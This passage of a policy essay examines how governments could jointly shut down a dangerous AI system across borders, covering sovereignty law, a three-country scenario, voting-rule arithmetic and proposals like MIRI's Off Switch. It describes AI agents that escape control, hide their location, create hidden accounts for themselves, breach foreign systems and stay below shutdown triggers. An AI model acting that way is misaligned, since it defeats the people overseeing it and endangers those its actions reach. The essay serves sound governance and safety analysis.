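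The lawyers had clearly thought about the *Lotus* rule. Hasherezade and Segura, writing for the security company Malwarebytes, quote an American affidavit specifying that "foreign law enforcement agents, not FBI agents" replaced the file on an overseas server. In dealing with the servers, each police force acted within its own country.

The infected computers are a harder matter because police code ran on machines in many countries, and their owners were typically unaware even of the infection. The file also carried a timed command that uninstalled Emotet at 1 p.m. on 25 April by each computer's own clock. Germany's federal police led that step, and Europol said it was not involved, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. Lubin observes that cross-border police operations of this kind have caused little political tension so far. Governments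 may tolerate them because the code helps their own citizens.

A stop order for an AI agent could copy the Emotet takedown's division of labour, with each country acting at the same moment on its own territory. Other features of the operation would be hard to repeat. Emotet's operators had built an update channel that police could take over, and an escaped agent may not have one. Investigators had more than two years to map the network, and Emotet could not notice them and move on its own. People were also glad to lose the malware, whereas a bank that relies on an AI model will want to keep the model. Emotet was back by November 2021, about ten months after the takedown.

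### Acting without consent

If the host state refuses, doesn't answer, or can't be identified because the agent has hidden its location, officials could consider breaking into the server and stopping the agent themselves. Wilde and Landi (2024), in *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime*, find that Western police have become more assertive in disrupting criminals' systems. They consider the trend generally positive but warn that it creates policy problems at home and abroad.

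States disagree about whether such operations are lawful. In a 2013 United Nations survey that Lubin cites, two-thirds of 47 responding states said foreign police may not enter computer systems on their territory without formal permission. The rest thought it could be permissible, for example when the matter is urgent, national security is threatened or police cannot know where the data is. The UN's crime office, UNODC, teaches that unauthorised access can violate sovereignty even when its purpose is to stop a cyberattack.

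Some states have acted in ways that conflict with their stated legal positions. The Dutch government declared in 2019 that investigating across a border traditionally violates sovereignty unless the other country permits it. But Lubin notes that in the early 2010s, Dutch police acted against a foreign botnet and against a hidden server containing child sexual abuse material without seeking the host countries' cooperation.

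Governments also disagree about when a cyber operation breaches another state's sovereignty. According to CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, France considers any unauthorised entry into its systems by another state a breach. CCDCOE says Germany and the Netherlands endorse a narrower test, under which the entry must also infringe the state's territorial integrity, for instance by damaging equipment, or interfere with a function of government. Britain has argued since 2018 that international law contains no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* describes a wider split, in which Russia and China insist on strict national control and Western states favour an open global internet.

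The French and German tests differ less for a shutdown than for a search, because stopping a model deprives somebody of its use, whereas reading a file leaves the machine as it was. The Tallinn Manual, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, says its experts agreed that remotely disabling equipment can breach sovereignty but disagreed about how serious the loss of function had to be. Ending a process that the owner can restart the next morning is probably a borderline case, while wiping the disks would more clearly be a breach.

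The rule of non-intervention is a smaller obstacle. It forbids a state from coercing another on matters that the other is free to decide, such as its political system or economic policy. Stopping a thief's AI agent on a rented server doesn't break the rule, because it doesn't coerce the host government. A state would break the rule if it disabled a foreign ministry's model to make the ministry change its policy.

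Two legal excuses might apply to an operation that breaches another state's sovereignty. One is the countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act by which a state presses another to end its own breach of international law. It can be used only against a state responsible for a breach, and there may be no such state if a criminal stole the model or the agent is malfunctioning. A government could argue that the host state is responsible because it knew about the agent and did nothing, but states disagree on whether international law requires them to prevent cyber harm from their territory.

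The other excuse, the plea of necessity, doesn't require anyone to be at fault. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* sets out its conditions:

- A grave and imminent peril threatens an essential interest of the state.
- The action is the only way to protect that interest.
- It does not seriously impair the essential interests of another state or of the international community.
- The state has not itself contributed substantially to the situation.

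CCDCOE has collected statements from eight states that accept the plea of necessity for cyber operations in some form: the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Norway is the most explicit about third countries. It says that if an attacker uses infrastructure in one, the victim may under certain conditions disrupt the attack there, even though this violates the third country's sovereignty. Germany would allow the plea before anyone has established where an attack came from. The Dutch government lists a collapse of virtually the entire internet and severe shocks to financial markets as situations that might qualify. Sweden expects the plea to succeed "only rarely".

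If an agent on a server in the Emirates were shutting down Norwegian hospitals one after another, the peril would be grave and imminent. Disabling a single rented machine wouldn't seriously harm the Emirates, but disabling a cloud region that Emirati hospitals also use might. The "only way" condition is the hardest to meet. If Emirati officials answered the phone and could reach the data centre in an hour, Norway would have another way, unless the hospitals couldn't wait that long. A state that never called would struggle to prove it had no alternative. If the agent had escaped from a Norwegian government laboratory, Norway might be unable to plead necessity at all.

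If an agent conceals its location, officials don't know which country to contact. Lubin discusses the legal scholar Stephen Allen's view that, as the law stands, police who don't know where data is should do nothing. Lubin finds this unacceptable when police face serious crime or an urgent security threat. As a compromise, he proposes letting them use hacking tools only to identify and locate the target, after which the normal duty to cooperate with the host country would apply again. This would also be a workable first step against an agent, but one that copies itself quickly could spread to other machines in the hour officials might need to find it and contact the host country.

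Necessity also protects a state only against claims by other states. Officers who break into a foreign server may still be committing a crime under the host country's law, and they need authority under their own country's law. In May 2025 Japan passed a law that lets its police and armed forces disable servers being used for serious cyberattacks, including servers abroad. They normally need approval from an independent committee. The Japanese government has cited necessity as the basis in international law for such operations. Few other countries have set out in advance who may approve them.

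### When one country says stop and another says continue

A company may face a stop order from one government and a duty to continue from another. Some countries have blocking statutes, which forbid companies to obey certain foreign laws. The EU's statute bars European companies from complying with listed American sanctions laws on Cuba and Iran without the European Commission's permission, and lets them sue to recover losses those laws cause. The export-control act behind the June order isn't on the list. The Commission could propose adding it, but that would take months, so the statute is more relevant to a long trade dispute than to a sudden shutdown. China's rules are more flexible, because since 2021 its commerce ministry has been able to prohibit compliance with a particular foreign measure.

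A host state could also order a data centre to keep a service running because hospitals or airports need it. The foreign stop order may be valid against the developer, but the host state controls the police where the servers are. American courts consider a foreign prohibition when they decide what a company must do and how severely to punish it for disobeying, but the prohibition doesn't automatically excuse the company.

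Cloud companies have started to sell protection against American orders. Microsoft, Chavez writes, has pledged to contest any order to suspend its European operations, and plans to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if the company had to stop. Amazon has a European cloud with separate governance and local staff, and Google offers one that customers can disconnect completely from outside networks. Chavez writes that these measures can't prevent a cut-off, but can slow one down and make it harder to hide.

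A slower cut-off is an improvement for a government worried about a trade dispute, but the delay could be disastrous if the model itself has become dangerous. A model running in a fully disconnected cloud would be out of its developer's reach, much like the licensed copy in case C. It couldn't use the internet either, which would reduce the danger somewhat, but only people on the site could stop it. Customers who run models this way therefore need their own switch and trained staff.

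Chavez proposes that Washington allow itself to cut off allies only on specific grounds, and that AI systems supporting essential public services keep running even in an emergency. The second rule is a good one when a few of the model's users are at fault, but, like any exemption for hospitals, it would be unsafe if people lost control of the model.

Contracts create a further conflict. As Chavez points out, a sanctions order overrides any contract to the contrary, so the provider has to stop. Its customers may still be able to claim damages. If an Irish hospital's contract is under Irish law and the service runs in Dublin, an American order does not make the service illegal in Ireland, where the provider must deliver it. An Irish court might then hold the provider liable for the interruption, unless the contract excuses stopping to comply with foreign law. Developers can avoid much of this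 dispute by adding that excuse to their contracts now, along with a clause for emergency stops they make on their own judgement.

Suppose an American court orders a one-day shutdown that costs Irish customers €3 million, and the evidence turns out to be wrong. The customers or the developer would probably bear that loss. A private party that asks a federal court for a temporary injunction usually has to provide security for such losses, but the US government does not, and claims against the government for its officials' policy decisions tend to fail. International law is slightly better for the victims, because a state that relies on necessity may still have to compensate others for material losses.

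A data-centre manager who expects to be sued for stopping a customer's machine, but not for waiting, will wait for a court order. A law could protect operators from such lawsuits if they stop a system in good faith after an official warning, and compensate customers from public funds if the warning was false. Governments would then pay for their own mistakes, which might make them check the evidence more carefully.

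### One developer, three countries

A developer in California runs its model on its own servers in Ireland and on rented servers in a local company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. A bank in Tokyo runs a licensed copy on its own machines. Engineers discover that the model is creating hidden accounts for itself, and the developer decides to stop every copy.

The times below are rough estimates, measured from that decision. They assume that the people concerned can be reached and the evidence is ready to send.

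| Copy | Who can stop it | By what right | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Developer, from California | Its own control of the servers | About 6 minutes, including checks |
| Ireland, if the developer refuses | Irish court, through the local subsidiary or data centre | Territorial authority | Hours to days |
| Emirates | Developer, or the data centre at its request | Control of the software; the rental contract | Minutes to hours |
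| Emirates, if both refuse | Emirati authorities | Territorial authority | Perhaps a day if they are willing; months by formal request |
| Tokyo | The bank | Its own control, or a duty in the licence | Under an hour if the right person answers |
| Tokyo, if the bank refuses | Japanese regulator or court | Territorial authority | Days to weeks |

If everyone cooperates, the developer can carry out the stop without any government's help. An American order would give it more reason to act but would not let it stop any more servers. If the developer refused, American officials would have to find a legal basis for an order, since no statute written for AI provides one. A court order against the developer in California could require it to stop the Irish and Emirati servers as well, because it controls them from there. The order could not make the developer stop the bank's copy, but it could require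 the developer to warn the bank and enforce the licence.

The Tokyo copy would probably determine the total shutdown time. In case A's time budget, detection, verification and decision take 55 minutes. If the developer calls the bank only then, and the bank needs 45 minutes to find the right manager and shut the model down, the last copy stops after 100 minutes. If the developer calls when verification begins, five minutes after the first sign of danger, the bank can be ready by minute 50 and stop its copy at about the same time as the others, keeping the total near 61 minutes. Calling early has little downside, and the developer can cancel the request if the alarm is false.

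If the bank refuses, Japan's financial regulator could use the Banking Act to order it to suspend all or part of its business. Such an order applies to banking services, so it might end the services that use the model but leave the model running on an internal server. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on voluntary cooperation and has no penalties. A court could enforce the licence if the developer had included a duty to stop on notice.

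The conflict is harder to resolve in the Emirates. Suppose the government there tells the data centre to keep the model running because an airport depends on it. The developer can still shut down the running copies from California, but the data centre could then disconnect the developer and restart the model from weights on its disks. It couldn't restart the model if the developer had encrypted the weights and withheld the key, or if the servers needed permission that expires unless renewed. Both methods work because they leave the Emirati operator dependent on California, which many host governments want to avoid.

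Washington would have some leverage in that dispute. Chavez reports that the Trump administration has promised the Emirates continued access to American chips as long as they keep to agreed security terms, and that officials called the promise "ironclad". A threat to withhold future chips might persuade the Emirates within days or weeks, but it wouldn't stop the chips they already have. An American cyber operation against the data centre would be faster, but it would be hard to justify as necessary if the Emirati government was in contact with Washington and disagreed about the danger.

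Japan would be in a weaker position if it were the first to see the danger and the developer didn't believe it. Japanese officials could act against the bank's copy and fine the developer's Tokyo office, if it has one. They would need the developer, the two host states or an American court to stop the servers in Ireland and the Emirates. Japan's 2025 law would help only if the model were using those servers for a serious cyberattack, and hidden accounts alone would probably not meet that test.

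## Agreeing in advance on a joint shutdown

Several countries can stop an AI system within minutes only if their governments don't have to negotiate first. In case A's latency budget, the decision takes 20 minutes. If three governments each need 20 minutes and consult one after another, the total rises from 61 minutes to 101. If each also spends half an hour verifying the alarm before the next begins, the total is 161 minutes. If they work at the same time from the same evidence, they could still finish in 61 minutes.

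### What the states would have to settle

Officials in different countries need a trigger that they can all check and would describe in the same way. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest two kinds. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, proposes cases where an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in the US or China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

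Triolo's trigger would cover the July break-in at Hugging Face and an OpenAI agent that, according to Australia, breached a government health data portal. It would also cover trivial trespasses, so it suits a warning better than a shutdown. Chan's trigger is serious enough for a shutdown but would be met too late to protect the first hospital affected. States could agree to warn each other about any unauthorised access, and to order a shutdown if an agent has reached machines in a second country and its developer can't confirm within 30 minutes that the agent has stopped.

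Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. In July, Hugging Face knew about the attack well before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The duty to report should therefore cover victims as well as developers, and somebody has to compare their reports.

That job could go to an office in each country where someone answers the phone at any hour. The staff need to be able to read the logs, and someone on every shift needs the authority to sign an order. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders, so the office also needs a tested way to reach them day or night.

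A shutdown order issued in Japan has no force in Ireland unless Irish law recognizes it. EU law provides for this kind of recognition between member states, but the process is slow. As Perez notes, if one member state restricts an AI system that breaks the AI Act and the restriction is found justified, every other member state must restrict the system too. The other states have up to three months to object, and the Commission then has until six months after the original notice to rule. For a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, the Commission decides only whether the first state's measure was justified, and may propose other measures.

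In an emergency, operators would have to obey a stop order before governments had debated it. Each country could pass a law requiring its data centres to carry out a stop order with a valid digital signature from a partner state. A manager in Dublin, for example, would check the signature and stop the model without judging the evidence or waiting for an Irish court. The Irish government could still cancel the order later.

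Governments also have to agree on what evidence to send. A standard alert might give the model's identity, the machines' addresses, the times of the main events, a sample of the logs and what the developer has already tried. Triolo expects an incident channel to last only if both sides protect sensitive information. A short, fixed form would help, because officials could decide beforehand which fields they can fill in without revealing a company's secrets or their own spying methods.

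Countries set their own terms for letting the Boeing 737 MAX fly again. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. American regulators cleared it in November 2020 and European regulators in January 2021, but Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights until January 2023. The different dates did little harm because each country controls which aircraft can fly in its airspace. An AI agent restarted in Texas could immediately reach a hospital's computers in Shanghai, so the countries that stopped it would want to see evidence of a repair before any of them let it run again.

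### Reactors and stock exchanges

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days, until after alarms at a Swedish power station had revealed the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to notify any country that may be affected by a release of radiation, and to say what happened, when and exactly where. Each party must name a contact point that is always available. The convention is a good model for the contacts and the alert form.

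But the convention only obliges states to inform each other. It gives nobody the power to order a foreign reactor shut down. A reactor also stays in one place, and its neighbours can measure the radiation themselves. Sweden could tell that the fallout came from somewhere else, whereas a hospital under attack from an AI agent may see only a rented server in a third country. Under the convention, states may also choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. AI incidents would probably divide in the same way. Sisson separates research accidents from deliberate attacks, and no government is likely to report its own attack.

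Stock exchanges offer a better model for the trigger. When the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, share trading stops on every American exchange for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13 per cent, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The two shorter halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. These halts took effect four times in March 2020. Nobody had to debate whether the trigger had been met, and traders knew when the market would reopen.

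Joint trading halts work because the exchanges share one regulator and one public index. No index measures loss of control over AI, and two governments looking at the same logs may disagree about whether an agent is misbehaving. A published trigger can also change behaviour. China introduced trading halts in January 2016 and abandoned them within a week, after they closed the market early on two days. Many blamed the halts for worsening the falls, because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. A hostile agent that knew the trigger for a joint shutdown might stay just below it, so officials also need the power to act on a pattern that no single threshold catches.

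### One signature, two or three

Suppose three states have agreed on everything except how many of them must sign a stop order. In a real emergency, each signs in time with probability 0.9. When the alarm is false, each signs by mistake with probability 0.01. If they decide independently, the results are:

| Who must sign | Real emergencies stopped in time | False alarms that cause a stop |
|---|---|---|
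| Any one of three | 99.9% | about 3% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | about 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

If one signature is enough, the stop fails only if all three states are late, which has a probability of 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If two are required, the stop succeeds if exactly two states sign in time (3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3 per cent) or all three do (0.9³ = 72.9 per cent). The last column uses the same formulas with 0.01 in place of 0.9.

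Whether a stop should require one, two or all three governments depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose the governments receive ten false alarms for every real emergency. Then letting any one state order a stop is best if a missed emergency does more than about 11 times as much harm as a wrongful stop. Unanimity is best only if a wrongful stop does more than about 80 times as much harm as a missed emergency. For a system that might kill thousands of people, letting one state order a stop could well be justified.

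The states could instead let a new international body decide. If the body is as reliable as one national office, it will stop 90 per cent of emergencies in time and 1 per cent of false alarms by mistake. Requiring two of three states to agree would do better on both counts, so the body is worthwhile only if its staff are considerably better than any one government's. They might be, because the body could attract good engineers and would not be protecting a national champion. Its voting rules also matter. Under rules like the UN Security Council's, the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are concentrated, could each veto a shutdown.

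States could also combine the rules. Any one of them could order a 24-hour suspension, which would lapse unless a second state confirmed it. On the figures above, ten false alarms a year would cause a wrongful suspension about once every three years, but few of these suspensions would last longer than a day. Lifting a confirmed suspension would also require two states to agree, so neither the developer's home government nor a hostile rival could decide the outcome alone.

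### When the signatures are not independent

The three states probably wouldn't decide independently, because they would be reading the same developer's logs and allies tend to trust each other's intelligence. Suppose a tenth of each state's wrongful signatures come from a shared source, such as a forged log that deceives all three. If two of the three signatures are enough for a shutdown, the rate of wrongful stops roughly quadruples, to 0.12 per cent. If all three are required, it rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand, so the third signature adds much less protection than the table suggests.

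Delays have shared causes too. If a network failure cuts off all three offices in 2 per cent of emergencies, no voting rule can produce a timely shutdown in more than 98 per cent of them. One remedy is to reduce what the offices have in common, by giving them separate communication links and evidence from the victim as well as the developer.

Politics also makes the figure of 0.9 doubtful. The developer's home government may hesitate because a stop would hurt one of its most valuable companies. If it signs in time in only half of emergencies, and the other two states each still sign in time with probability 0.9, a two-of-three rule succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a unanimity rule about 40 per cent. The home government may also have the best access to the evidence, in which case the other two will be slower than usual.

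### The Off Switch programme

Barnett and Scher want to prepare for a much larger stop. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards human extinction as a likely result of the present course of AI development. Their "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world halt dangerous AI work on demand. They use "Halt" for the worldwide moratorium, which would last until researchers could justify resuming. A government could therefore help to build the Off Switch before deciding whether to support a Halt.

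Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three others. In a US National Project, the US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies in the lead. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries hold each other back by threatening to wreck each other's AI projects. The table gives their ratings of the risks, where "lock-in" means that harmful conditions, such as a worldwide authoritarian regime, become permanent.

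| Plan | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Two advocates of a Halt made these judgements, and their low rating for war seems optimistic. If one large country refused to stop, the others would have to tolerate its progress or force it to comply. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that their plan would be difficult to implement, would delay AI's benefits and isn't a complete strategy. Much of it is still a list of research questions, including how international a Halt must be and what governments should do in an emergency.

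In a companion paper, Barnett and colleagues list 35 technical measures that a halt might use, and rate the readiness of 15 as high, 12 as medium and eight as low. Those rated high include tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres, both of which would also help with an emergency stop.

Their two plans show how different a halt and an emergency stop can be. The "Last-minute Wake-up" is for governments that act only after substantial harm. They would deal with the immediate emergency and then monitor AI computing worldwide. The "Chip Production Moratorium" would pause the manufacture of new AI chips. This would be unusually easy to verify, because only dozens of highly advanced factories make the chips, and rival states could use satellite images and electricity readings to check for themselves that the factories had closed. But it would do nothing about an agent already running on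 existing chips.

For emergencies, Barnett and colleagues suggest strong identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance websites. These checks would make it harder for a rogue system to rent machines or hire people. The checks belong in a joint agreement because a system that fails one in one country can try a provider in another.

### Perez's two layers of reform

Perez starts with systems that are already running. The first layer of his reform combines the duty to stop systems at each site, the emergency authority over infrastructure, and an enforceable right for supervising authorities and independent evaluators to see the evidence a stop depends on.

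His second layer is preparation for a stop that fails. He argues that failure in complex, tightly connected systems should be treated as normal, so he calls for redundant controls and fallbacks that don't depend on AI. In a joint shutdown, each country would need its own fallbacks. A hospital that normally sends patients or paperwork across a border in a crisis may find that its neighbour has lost the same model at the same time.

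These are proposals for law, and three countries could adopt them without a treaty. Each would then have working controls and officials with the authority to use them on its own territory, so an agreement would only need to coordinate the timing. In the earlier example of servers in the Emirates, the local data centre would have to maintain a shutdown control, and Emirati officials could order its use. The right to evidence is harder to extend across borders. An evaluator with access to a developer's logs in California would have no automatic right to see the data centre's records in Abu Dhabi, so the countries would need to accept the same evaluators or each other's findings.

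In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Perez answers that slowing development doesn't settle who may stop a system that is already running, or on what evidence. He is right, though a slower pace would give governments more time to settle those questions.

### What governments have agreed so far

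No international agreement yet provides for a joint shutdown. In his survey, Perez finds no binding stop requirement in the Council of Europe's AI convention, the G7's code of conduct or the OECD's AI principles. The OECD comes closest by recommending that people be able to override, repair and safely decommission AI systems as appropriate.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The commitments are voluntary, and no government can use them to order a stop.

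The United States and China have come closer to a working contact. American and Chinese officials first discussed an emergency channel in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At follow-up talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. That November, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in spring 2026.

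On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI). China's statement the next day was almost identical but used "AI" instead of "SI"; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both. Both governments expected the next exchange in November.

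According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the channel would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents. He also said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, a week later, the two governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

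Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention the channel. The next day, Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" on AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he didn't explain what these would be or when negotiations would start.

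Bessent also said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such an agreement concerns who starts an attack and gives neither country a way to stop the other's AI system. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

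Even a fully staffed channel would only carry warnings, and the country receiving one would still need its own power to act. A warning could have helped in a case like July's if a foreign victim had held the evidence OpenAI lacked.

### Reasons not to sign, or to cheat

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". American policy gives them some reason for suspicion. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counts the new curbs among the threats to the truce. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He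 thought September's modest results might be near the most the relationship could support.

The incentive to cheat depends heavily on how long the stop lasts. A country with a three-month lead loses about 1 per cent of it by stopping one model for a day, even if all its other work stops too. If it halts for a year and its rival continues, it ends up nine months behind. Rivals could therefore accept a short emergency stop long before they trusted each other enough for MIRI's Halt. They may still hide incidents, because an alert would show a competitor what a country's models can do and where its controls are weak.

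A government might also use the switch for coercion. If any one state may order a stop, China could suspend an American company's best model during a major product launch, or the United States could suspend a Chinese model during a trade dispute. The June order was a recent case of one government's decision cutting off American allies. A 24-hour limit would reduce the damage. States could also agree to compensate victims of unjustified orders and to suspend the signing rights of any country that repeatedly misuses them. These measures would not reassure a country that expects to need its AI systems in a war, so any early agreement would probably exclude military systems.

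Thieves could also use stolen signing keys to forge a stop order. Suppose each of three states has a 1 per cent chance each year of having its key stolen. If one signature is enough, a forgery would be possible in about 3 per cent of years. If two are needed, the figure falls to about 0.03 per cent, provided that the thefts are independent. They may not be, since governments that buy the same security hardware could lose their keys through the same flaw. As with a single developer's orders, restarting should take more signatures than stopping, and states should keep the restart keys separately.

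Verification is difficult even between friendly governments. Japanese officials could check that a model no longer answers requests from Tokyo, but not that its developer has stopped running it privately in Texas. Resident inspectors could read the power meters and check the machines, and Barnett and colleagues consider such monitoring technically ready. But rivals would have to let each other's inspectors into some of their most valuable buildings, and the inspectors would still miss any secret site. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how even the military pledge will work. An agreement limited to models offered to the public would be easier to check, but it would leave out internal tests like the one that led to the July attack.
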